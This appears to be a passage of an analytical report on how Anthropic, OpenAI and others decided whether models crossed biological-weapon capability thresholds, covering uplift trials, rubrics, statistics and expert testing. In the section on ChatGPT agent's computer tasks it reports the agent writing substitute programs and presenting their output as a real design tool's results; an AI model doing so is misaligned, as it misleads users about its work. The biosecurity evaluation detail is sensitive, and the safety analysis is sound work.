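The control group averaged 25 per cent (plus or minus 13 points), the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent (plus or minus 11) and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent (plus or minus 13). Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to get an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released, so 1.70 may be too low. Anthropic planned further tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

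All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors. The rubric gives credit for each correct part of a plan, so a plan with nine sound steps out of ten could score 90 per cent and still fail because of one fatal mistake. Opus 4 therefore helped participants write much better plans in the trial, but none of them wrote a plan that would work.

The trial measured help with research and planning. No one tried to carry out a plan, so the trial did not test manual skill or whether the model could help troubleshoot a failed experiment.

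### The limits of 2.8 and 5

Anthropic did not explain in either system card how it arrived at its two limits for uplift, 5 for significant additional risk and 2.8 for acceptable risk. In February it described them as limits for a "real-world" trial, in which people would have to deal with materials, equipment and tacit knowledge and keep going when things went wrong.

Anthropic applied the same limits to written plans and called this conservative. The reasoning seems to be that a model helps more with written planning than with practical obstacles, so uplift should be larger on paper than in a laboratory. A model that stays under 2.8 on paper would then also stay under it in a laboratory.

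That argument has a weakness, because nobody can score above 100 per cent. With a control group at 25 per cent, the largest possible uplift is fourfold, so no model could have reached the fivefold upper limit, however dangerous it was. In a laboratory, where unaided novices might almost never succeed, the ratio could be much larger. Raising the success rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, for example, would be a fivefold uplift. Uplift on paper could therefore be smaller than uplift in practice, which is the opposite of what the conservative reading assumes.

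In May, Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the fivefold limit, but did not define the term. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, this limit was also impossible to reach, since 25 plus 80 is 105. It may instead mean an average score of 80 per cent in the assisted group, which Anthropic had named before the February trials as a sign of ASL-3 capabilities. In that case, the Opus 4 group would have fallen 17 points short.

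The lower limit, an uplift of 2.8, corresponds to an average score of 70 per cent, only seven points more than the Opus 4 group achieved.

### Why 2.53 was too close to 2.8

An uplift of 2.53 is below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic called it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3. One reason is that the policy requires a model to be well below the threshold. Another is that the trial was small, and a group of ten people gives only a rough estimate of an average.

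Anthropic did not specify what its plus-or-minus figures represent. Suppose they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual scores vary, and that each group had ten people. The uncertainty in a group's average is then 13 divided by the square root of 10, or about 4.1 points. That is 16 per cent of the control group's average and 6.5 per cent of the Opus 4 group's. Together these give an uncertainty of about 18 per cent in the ratio (√(0.164² + 0.065²) ≈ 0.177), and an approximate 95 per cent interval of

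2.53 × e^(±1.96 × 0.177), or about 1.8 to 3.6.

The limit of 2.8 is well inside this range. If Opus 4's true uplift had been exactly 2.8, more than a quarter of trials this size would have produced a figure of 2.53 or lower. If the plus-or-minus figures are already margins of error for the averages, the range is wider, at about 1.4 to 4.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, because a few percentage points are a large share of a score as low as 25 per cent.

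For Sonnet 4, the same calculation gives an interval of about 1.2 to 2.4, which is below 2.8. On these assumptions, the trial was just large enough to help rule out Sonnet 4 and too small to rule out Opus 4, which is how Anthropic treated the two models. Anthropic did not publish such a calculation, so this one suggests that its decision was reasonable but cannot show how the company reached it.

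### How a new rubric changed the February result

Anthropic had run two similar trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which participants had 12 hours over two days. Participants from Sepal averaged 24 per cent without the model and 50 per cent with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27 per cent without it and 57 per cent with it, and one employee with the model scored 91 per cent. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model as without it.

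By May, Deloitte had updated its rubric, which lowered 3.7 Sonnet's uplift to 1.53. This makes the progress from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 look much larger, because Opus 4's uplift was 20 per cent higher than the original February figure but 65 per cent higher than the revised one.

A new rubric can lower the ratio of assisted to unaided scores in more than one way. Suppose that unaided plans scored 24 points under the old rubric and assisted plans scored 50. If the new rubric gave more credit for easy steps that everyone gets right, the scores might rise to 45 and 69. The ratio would fall to 1.53 even though the model still added about 25 points. If the new rubric were instead stricter about mistakes that Claude tended to introduce, unaided plans might stay at 24 while assisted plans dropped to 37. The ratio would be nearly the same, but the model would have helped less than it first appeared.

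Anthropic did not publish the revised group scores, so readers cannot tell which of these happened. The May control group, presumably marked under the new rubric, scored 25 per cent, close to the 24 and 27 per cent of February. This better fits the stricter marking of assisted plans, although different people may have taken part.

Whatever the cause, the new rubric lowered the uplift for 3.7 Sonnet by 27 per cent, while Opus 4 was only 10 per cent below the limit of 2.8. If the new rubric lowered Opus 4's uplift by the same proportion, the old one would have given a ratio of about 3.5. The effect on Opus 4 may have been different, because the two groups may have made different kinds of mistakes. But the choice of rubric could plausibly have determined whether Opus 4 fell above or below the limit, which is another reason not to treat 2.53 as a pass.

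Differences in the models' safeguards also complicate the comparison between the February and May trials. Participants in February used several preview versions, and Anthropic noted that it had designed one of them to refuse less often. Refusals may therefore have held some participants back. In May, every assisted participant had a model with its safeguards removed, so part of the apparent improvement could come from fewer refusals.

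### What the other tests showed

Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier model and Sonnet 4 on some of Anthropic's remaining biological tests for this threshold, but the three models were hard to tell apart on the rest.

| Evidence | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ASL-2 | Claude Sonnet 4, ASL-2 | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.1 in February, 1.53 under the new rubric | 1.70 | 2.53 |
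| Expert questioning | Better than its predecessor at times | Similar to 3.7 Sonnet | Substantially higher risk in some areas |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five attempts | Below Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 or 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the human baseline | Above the baseline, below 3.7 Sonnet | Slightly above 3.7 Sonnet |

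For the expert questioning, Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity spent three days talking with each model, with and without its refusals. They judged, without a set pass mark, whether releasing the model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk. They found Sonnet 4 much like 3.7 Sonnet, but reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

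Opus 4 still made critical errors. In February, Anthropic had written that the errors of 3.7 Sonnet "would have prevented real-world success". In May, it wrote that the errors of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 would have done so "for many actors", which leaves open that some would succeed. Anthropic used that phrase for both new models, so the wording cannot explain why it treated them differently.

Of all the tests, these conversations most resembled the prolonged help that worried Anthropic, because an expert could follow up on a vague answer and see whether the model did better. But they depended on the opinions of a few people, and the transcripts are not public. An expert will also often notice a wrong answer that a novice would act on.

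The long virology tasks tested the model working on its own with software tools. SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop two of them, each of which combined planning and design with writing laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one, above the 80 per cent Anthropic had set for ruling a model in. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its level of concern, but it did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

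Such restraint is reasonable because the 83 per cent is the best of five attempts, and a novice with five different answers may not know which one is right. Anthropic preferred the average score on a separate set of biology questions for the same reason, since an attacker could not check the answers. On the other virology task, Opus 4 succeeded within five attempts 72 per cent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would be about 22 per cent per attempt, compared with about 18 per cent for Sonnet 4. The improvement also came mainly from the computer-based design work and less from the laboratory protocols, which are the part closest to troubleshooting.

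Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent on the two tasks. Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation when a model scores between 50 and 80 per cent, so the company must have relied on the planning trial and the experts to keep Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. These scores cannot be compared with February's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7 per cent then but scored lower than Sonnet 4 on both tasks in May, so either the tasks or the way of scoring them must have changed.

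Opus 4 did not reach Anthropic's threshold on the knowledge questions, however. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons and compared the model's answers with those of novices, people with relevant degrees, and experts with doctorates. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, below the threshold of 27 and no better than earlier models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was 17 in the February system card and 18 in the May card.

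On its own, this result would have placed Opus 4 safely below the threshold. Anthropic gave it little weight because people had graded the answers by hand and the scores varied. The threshold was also questionable for ruling a model out, since a model might help a novice a lot without outperforming experts on four out of five questions.

The written laboratory tests added little. Anthropic considered the Virology Capabilities Test saturated, but between February and May it had lowered the threshold from expert-level performance in every subfield to matching the average virologist. It had also declared the LAB-Bench tasks saturated in February and no longer valid for ruling a model out, but it used them again in May.

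### The evidence that moved the decision

The planning trial, the experts' judgement and the long virology tasks separated Opus 4 from the two models that stayed under ASL-2. When Anthropic summarised its decision, it mentioned the virology tasks, the more worrying expert sessions and better use of tools. In a separate passage, it wrote that the planning trial's result was too close to rule out ASL-3. The troubleshooting and knowledge questions had little influence on the decision because they hardly distinguished the models.

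The experts' findings probably deserve the most weight, because the experts used the models in roughly the way an attacker would and found a clear difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The planning trial produced an uplift below its own limit, but with wide uncertainty and a recently revised rubric, and the gains on the virology tasks came mostly from computer work. None of this evidence showed that Opus 4 could get a novice through laboratory work. But Anthropic was trying to show that the model was safe, and for that purpose the three worrying results outweighed the one reassuring score, which came from an unreliable test.

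The February argument about tacit knowledge also applied to Opus 4, since its tests left out manual skill too. In February, however, the case for safety had also rested on weaker test results. By May the results were stronger, so the case would have depended mostly on tacit knowledge. Anthropic could not rely on that because it was still uncertain how much hands-on skill mattered, and it had funded longer-term studies to find out.

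Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a similar account in an interview with Perrigo for the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He said the company wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out that a model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he added, only that it was too close to rule out.

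Kaplan also went further, saying that Anthropic's modelling suggested someone might be able to make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. This is hard to reconcile with a trial in which every plan contained critical failures. He may have been referring to the probabilistic model described in the system card, which Anthropic used to estimate real-world uplift from its test results. Anthropic did not publish the model's estimates, so readers cannot tell how likely it considered this outcome. Kaplan's other claim, that Opus 4 did significantly better in the trials than both Google search and earlier models, matches the published scores.

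### From provisional measure to standard practice

Anthropic had called the May decision provisional and left open a return to ASL-2. By February 2026 it had instead extended ASL-3 to several more models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, stayed under ASL-2.

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its successors pose. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts still disagreed about tacit knowledge, and the company could test only safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It judged that its models' overall contribution to catastrophic risk, with the safeguards in place, was "very low but not negligible".

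In the same report, Anthropic described a simpler rule that required ASL-3 for any model whose general capabilities, judged by automated tests, were similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It reserved the more expensive planning trial for weaker models, where the result could show whether ASL-2 was enough. It therefore did not run the trial on Opus 4.6, and the report repeats the May 2025 figures for Opus 4 instead. The report also lists 2.8 as the ASL-3 threshold and omits the fivefold limit, which no model could have reached.

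This saves effort, since a trial has little practical value if the company intends to apply the safeguards anyway. But it also means Anthropic stopped collecting evidence that might have shown the safeguards to be unnecessary. Scores on the automated tests kept rising. By February 2026 the best scores on the two long virology tasks were 89 per cent, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 91 per cent, from Opus 4.6. Both are above the threshold for ruling a model in. Opus 4.6 also passed the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks, including the one on interpreting figures, where Opus 4 had fallen short.

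In the policy it rewrote that month, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1, a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. A separate threshold, CB-2, covers new ones. Anthropic set aside radiological and nuclear weapons because access to materials limits their development more than knowledge does, so AI can do less to speed it up. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), safety levels such as ASL-3 now describe only the protections on existing models, because fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for planning ahead.

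The CB-2 threshold has since become harder to reach. It once covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic accepts that its models may give threat actors significant uplift, but judges that they do not meet the new threshold. These decisions also depend heavily on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of a model from September 2026, found that most of the case for placing the model below CB-2 came from human testers who identified weaknesses in its judgement, ideas and technical advice.

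Anthropic now routinely takes precautions at the lower threshold. In June 2026 it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 provided limited uplift. In July it treated the more capable Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. By October it had done the same for Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to the small model it had kept under ASL-2. It based that decision only on automated tests, without a human trial.

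Anthropic (2026) found Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, broadly as capable as earlier models that it had "conservatively treated" as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. It therefore treated Opus 5.5 the same way and applied ASL-3 protections. These comparisons go back to Opus 4, but Anthropic has still not confirmed that any of the models crosses the threshold. It wrote in its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, also released that September, that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model does.

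## OpenAI's High designations from ChatGPT agent onward

OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High two months after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, and it had weaker evidence than Anthropic that its new model differed from earlier ones. The agent's troubleshooting scores were almost the same as its predecessors'. OpenAI argued that small improvements could add up to enough for a model to cross the threshold, even if each looked unimportant. It later treated GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as High too, but its stated reasons changed.

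| Release | Designation in biology | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Could help experts with planning, and was "on the cusp" of helping novices |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Below High | Much the same as for deep research |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | Small gains over models already near the threshold |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | Readiness for more capable updates |
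| GPT-Rosalind-5.5, June 2026 | Treated as High, like GPT-5.5 before it | Test results "met our threshold" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Treated as High | Three of four troubleshooting tests above indicative thresholds |

### From deep research to the June warning

Deep research is a tool that searches the web at length and writes reports on what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* rated it Medium under the framework then in force because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. A High rating required meaningful help to novices. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests, which it did not specify, showed its models "on the cusp" of giving such help, and it expected them to reach the High threshold in the near future. Experts who had made limited use of the model thought it would not fully enable the average novice.

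Deep research had already shown the same pattern against the human baselines that ChatGPT agent would show in July. A version without safeguards scored 62 per cent on SecureBio's virology questions, well above the human average of 40 per cent. Deep research scored up to 72 per cent on the Gryphon set, between the 80th-percentile expert's score and the expert consensus score, and 28 per cent on the written version of ProtocolQA, below the median scientist's score.

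In April, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed o3 and the smaller o4-mini and found that neither reached High. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* repeats the warning about the cusp almost word for word. OpenAI considered the models' help to experts a limited risk, because experts already know a great deal, but thought it might be an early sign of future developments. OpenAI was more definite in the Preparedness Framework it published that month, writing that its evaluations had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology.

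By June, OpenAI expected its coming models to reach High, although it placed o3 below that level. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. It was investing in laboratory studies of novices doing harmless tasks, but it chose to put safeguards in place without waiting for the results. Early versions of those safeguards were already running on o3. A High designation in July therefore required less additional work from OpenAI than it would have in February, when much of the work on safeguards was still to be done.

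### Where ChatGPT agent improved

On the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI treated the launch of ChatGPT agent as High, the threshold for models that can give novices meaningful help. OpenAI said only that it was treating the launch as if the model had this ability, but Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) explained the label as meaning that the model does have it.

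The troubleshooting scores reported earlier gave little evidence that anything had changed. OpenAI found that the agent outperformed its other models on ProtocolQA, but o3 was still the best performer on the Gryphon set when OpenAI compared its models again in August. A test of long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat also gave little evidence of a change, because the agent and o3 both scored above 20 per cent on every stage and OpenAI had warned since February that the test was close to saturation.

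The evidence of improvement came from eight members of SecureBio's staff, who tried a helpful-only version of the agent through the ChatGPT website. They found it roughly level with o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that involve finding and analysing many sources. They thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, ChatGPT agent answered 10 control questions that o3 reliably gets right but failed the 15 hard ones.

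The result was different on World-Class Biology, a very hard test that experienced biologists wrote to capture knowledge few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that o3 usually gets wrong and that require a thorough literature search. Some have answers that appear in only one publication. The agent answered 4 of the 10 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

This is decent evidence of a real difference, because a model with o3's average success rate of 15 per cent per question would get four or more right only about one time in twenty. But SecureBio had chosen questions on which o3 does badly and searching helps, which favoured the agent. The comparison supports the claim that the agent is better at finding obscure information, but it does not measure how much better the agent is at biology in general.

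Some of the other results may understate what the agent could do. While SecureBio was testing it on two private question sets, about human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores fell below o3's. SecureBio therefore has no clean comparison on those questions.

On computer tasks, the agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly completed a task about acquiring a pathogen, getting past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. After failing to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same. A specialist might notice that such results were made up, but a novice would probably use them.

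Two SecureBio virologists, who had six and ten years of experience with dangerous viruses, spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found it better than earlier models at giving accurate citations and links to obscure publications. It could also handle a long request covering background, experimental design, protocols and practical help in one exchange.

This suggests that the agent had improved mainly at finding and assembling information. In the milk example, it would be more likely than o3 to find the one paper that mentions detergent. Its results on the virology questions don't suggest that it would be better at inferring from the readings alone that detergent was the cause.

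### What the seven experts found

OpenAI also invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. They tried potentially dangerous tasks and then filled in a survey about how well the agent did, whom it would help, and how it compared with other models and resources they knew.

The experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged its biological knowledge and its answers about protocols and troubleshooting to be close to a specialist's. It did worse at carrying out tasks itself, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches.

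The 7.7 is an average of seven people's impressions on a ten-point scale, not a 77 per cent chance of success, and none of the seven tested the advice in a laboratory. OpenAI did not publish a corresponding rating for o3 or deep research. The rating is therefore consistent with a capable model, but it cannot show that the agent had improved on its predecessors, which OpenAI's argument depended on.

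The experts saw "substantial potential" for the agent to help users, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It could reduce days of reading to minutes. They thought that an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knows some biology, would still need practical skills and the ability to judge its answers. Errors could set semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real danger would come from a resourceful novice who kept going anyway.

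### A threshold about novices and a benefit for trained people

Under the High threshold, an undergraduate who knows some biology is a novice. The experts' conclusion about novices in July was close to that of a different set of experts in February, who had said that deep research, which OpenAI rated Medium, would not fully enable the average novice. The clearest new benefit in July was for people with more training than the threshold's novices.

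A reasonable explanation for this pattern is that people with laboratory experience can spot a bad answer and carry out a good one, so faster access to the literature is immediately useful to them. A novice with the same information still has to learn the manual skills and deal with errors. If so, models may help trained people first and novices later, and the benefit to graduate students would be a warning sign. OpenAI had suggested something similar in April when it described help to experts as a possible leading indicator.

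But a model can show a leading indicator of crossing a threshold without having crossed it. OpenAI's framework also doesn't clearly cover cases where a model helps a trained person with a known threat. High covers novices and known threats, while the next level, Critical, covers experts who develop new threats or a model that can carry out the whole process without human intervention.

OpenAI seems to have noticed the gap while preparing the launch. Its threat model for the agent has two main routes to harm, the one described by its High threshold and direct help to experts with known threats. Specialists OpenAI consulted had identified the second as an additional concern. OpenAI said it had guarded against both before the launch. Only three months earlier, it had called the help o3 could give experts a limited risk.

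The agent's help to trained people is a better reason for some of the July safeguards than the High threshold is. OpenAI could have argued that helping trained people with dangerous work warrants safeguards whether or not the agent also helps novices. But under its framework, the level that triggers the full set of safeguards before release is High, which is defined in terms of novices, so OpenAI had to make its case in those terms.

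### The argument from small gains

OpenAI conceded that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" when considered in isolation. It believed that collectively "steps like these can move the model across the High capability threshold". Written out in full, its argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold.
2. ChatGPT agent is slightly more capable than they were.
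3. Several small improvements can together take a model across the threshold.
4. If a model may have crossed, OpenAI should apply the safeguards without waiting for proof.

OpenAI stated the first three more or less directly, and the last is what it meant by a precautionary approach.

The claim that earlier models were close to the threshold is hard to check. OpenAI had been saying it since February, but never specified how close they were or what score would cross the threshold. Comparing the models with humans doesn't settle the question, because even GPT-4o had outscored the average virologist, while every model still scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA. The experts thought the average novice would not be fully enabled, but that could mean anything from slight help to nearly enough.

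ChatGPT agent was slightly more capable, judging by SecureBio's literature questions, but the improvement was in searching, and its scores on troubleshooting tests hardly changed. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra that it considers laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, one of the main bottlenecks for novices. Better searching therefore does less to help a novice succeed than better troubleshooting would.

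OpenAI's point about accumulation is sound, as the ten-step procedure from earlier shows. Suppose that five successive releases each raise a beginner's chance at every step by two percentage points, taking it from 80 to 90 per cent overall. The chance of completing the procedure then rises from 11 per cent to 14, 17, 22, 28 and finally 35. No release is a dramatic improvement on the one before, but together they more than triple the beginner's chance.

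If a release helps with only one step, such as finding the right paper, and makes success at that step certain, the beginner's overall chance rises from 11 to 13 per cent, and better searching cannot raise it further. Whether small gains add up therefore depends on which steps they improve, and OpenAI did not show that the 2025 gains improved the steps that stop novices.

The framework's fixed 2021 baseline handles the accumulation of small gains better, as long as someone measures the total gain since 2021. OpenAI could have compared novices using a helpful-only model with novices using only the tools of 2021, or the nearest practical substitute. It published no such comparison for the agent and relied instead on the argument from small gains.

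As OpenAI stated it, the argument also cannot rule out a High designation for any model that is even slightly better than one near the threshold. It sets no minimum size for the improvement and includes no test result that would show a model to be further from the threshold. It could clear a model that was no better than its predecessors, or a much weaker one. But a company's leading model is nearly always at least a little better than the last, so the outcome for these models is decided in advance.

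That may be acceptable in a precautionary rule. If abilities mostly rise, a rule that turns safeguards on and leaves them on will eventually be right, and the company avoids arguing over every release. But the designation stops being informative about the particular model. The argument would also have applied to o3 in April, which improved on deep research in some respects when OpenAI already considered its models to be on the cusp of High capability, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and the agent.

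Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly defended the decision without relying on accumulation. He accepted that OpenAI could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without comprehensive safeguards. This is the stronger defence, because it requires only that the chance of disaster be high enough to justify the safeguards. The new search ability and the second route to harm support this defence more than they support the claim that the agent was at the threshold for novices.

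### A comparison with novices, behind the safeguards

OpenAI ran a controlled comparison with novices and reported it among its safeguard tests. After piloting the method with experienced testers who had no biosafety background, it had a contractor recruit people trained in science and technology subjects other than biology. These recruits spent at least a day getting familiar with ChatGPT agent. Each then took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other resources but no language model, and one with the same resources plus the agent.

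Each of the two quizzes had 10 to 15 questions about making a different biological agent, so the comparison for each quiz is between different people. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

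The agent's users scored about six points higher on the first quiz and one point lower on the second. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which it called a large effect. Judging by the spread of the scores, that is about 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second. OpenAI's statistical tests indicated that an effect this large was unlikely on either quiz.

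A smaller benefit remains possible. The plus-or-minus figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the averages. Combining them gives a range of roughly 3 points worse to 15 points better on the first topic, and 13 points worse to 11 points better on the second, so a gain of ten points would fit both results. OpenAI fairly described the exercise as an imperfect proxy that gives "some additional reassurance".

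The more important limit is that participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product, with its safeguards on. If the agent gave them little help, it may have lacked the knowledge or refused, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The helpful-only agent did well enough on the experts' tasks to make refusals and filters a plausible explanation. The study is therefore evidence about the safeguarded product, while the High threshold concerns what the model can do without safeguards.

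This also means the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's planning trial, in which participants had up to two days and a version of Opus 4 without safeguards. Rerunning OpenAI's quizzes with the helpful-only agent would have separated the effect of the model from that of the safeguards.

Participants may also have had less relevant training than the people described in the threshold, since OpenAI chose them from outside biology. No participant performed an experiment or came back with a failed result. OpenAI cited the study as evidence that users could not gradually extract dangerous information over many sessions. A one-hour quiz is a weak test of that claim, because OpenAI's threat model involves an attacker who keeps asking for weeks or months.

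### GPT-5 and the reason of readiness

Three weeks later, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High. In the model's system card, *GPT-5*, the company again said it lacked definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices, and it described the model as remaining "on the cusp". OpenAI said it was applying the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates", which might be more capable.

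OpenAI no longer made the argument about small gains, and the new results would not have supported it. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3. On the Virology Capabilities Test, GPT-5 scored 41.4 per cent and o3 42.0. On SecureBio's other tests, GPT-5 did slightly better on World-Class Biology and slightly worse on human pathogens and molecular biology. On a long virology design task, the helpful-only versions of the two models scored 0.825 and 0.830.

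OpenAI also introduced TroubleshootingBench in this card. Its errors are more realistic than ProtocolQA's, so it could show an improvement that the older tests might have missed. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on the new test. ChatGPT agent kept the highest score on ProtocolQA.

The card also confirms that the virology questions had two human baselines because there were two versions of the test. OpenAI's earlier results came from the single-answer version, and it had now switched to the select-all version on SecureBio's recommendation.

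A developer that tests only the helpful-only version of a model could underestimate what the model can do. On SecureBio's human pathogen questions, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored 42.9 per cent and the ordinary version 53.7 per cent. Ordinary GPT-5 rarely refused these questions, so removing its refusals could add little to its score, and the extra training or the difference between versions may have made the helpful-only model less accurate.

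By August, OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High, although it had placed o3, a model of about the same ability, below High. Readiness is a sensible reason for this, because a company that expects to need safeguards soon can run them early, find the faults, and avoid switching them on in a hurry when an update improves the model. Anthropic had given a similar reason for preparing ASL-3 before it was sure that Opus 4 needed it. But this reason concerns OpenAI's plans and would hold even if GPT-5 had been slightly weaker than o3, so the High designation is not a finding about GPT-5's ability.

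That month, OpenAI still concluded that a weaker model, gpt-oss, did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI was making this model available for anyone to download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as dangerous as possible, using tasks related to creating biological threats and giving it web access. Even then, it performed worse than o3.

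This kind of test can support a finding that a model is below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues tried to do what a determined attacker would do and compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below the threshold. However, the conclusion is only as reliable as that earlier judgement, and OpenAI had been describing o3 as on the cusp of the threshold. An error would also be serious, because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, whereas it can add filters to its own service later.

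### Thresholds for the tests in 2026

OpenAI also treated GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with extra training for life sciences research, as High. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that the results "met our threshold for High capability", and later that the company was "treating this launch as High". The first wording suggests that OpenAI had found High capability, while the second suggests it was taking a precaution. Since OpenAI based both descriptions on the same kinds of written and computer tests as before, the first probably means only that the model reached the test scores OpenAI had chosen.

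In that card, OpenAI also presents troubleshooting as a benefit. It tested the model on real laboratory protocols, asking it to connect changes in a procedure with their results, and reported a score of 63.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. In the next part of the card, OpenAI uses similar questions as evidence of risk. It limited the model to approved organisations, whose scientists are the kind of trained users that the experts in 2025 had expected to benefit most.

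With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave its clearest account so far of how test results lead to a designation. It set an indicative threshold for each of four troubleshooting tests and treated the model as High because it exceeded three of those thresholds. OpenAI also considered expert testing, outside assessments and earlier laboratory studies with human participants.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
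|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Gryphon set | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four tests if its refusals on the Gryphon set count as correct answers, and two if they don't. OpenAI has not said how many a model must pass, so nobody outside the company can tell whether two would have been enough.

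The thresholds also differ in difficulty. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus as the threshold on the Gryphon set, but on the other tests it sets the threshold at or near the 80th-percentile expert's score. An 80th-percentile threshold on the Gryphon set would be 63 per cent, and deep research would have passed it in February 2025, when OpenAI rated that model Medium.

OpenAI may retire two tests, the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench, as saturated. Astra is above the threshold on one of the two tests that would remain and below it on the other. If OpenAI does retire them, the case for a High designation would depend much more on the expert sessions and on studies with people.

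Astra did not reach Critical in biology. OpenAI based that conclusion on four other tests, three of them new, in which models predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four, including with a helpful-only version. These tests concern expert work on new threats, so a low score has little bearing on whether the model can help a novice with a known threat.

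OpenAI wrote of the High designation that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". This is more open to a negative finding than the July 2025 argument, because it identifies a kind of evidence that could remove the designation. OpenAI has not specified what result would be enough, such as how small the difference between novices with and without the model would have to be, or how many participants a study would need.

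## What Google DeepMind, xAI and other developers decided

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Like OpenAI, it added safeguards although it could not tell whether its model had crossed a capability threshold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put filters on Grok 4 without asking whether the model had crossed one. Several developers of models that anyone can download announced no comparable decision.

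### An early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

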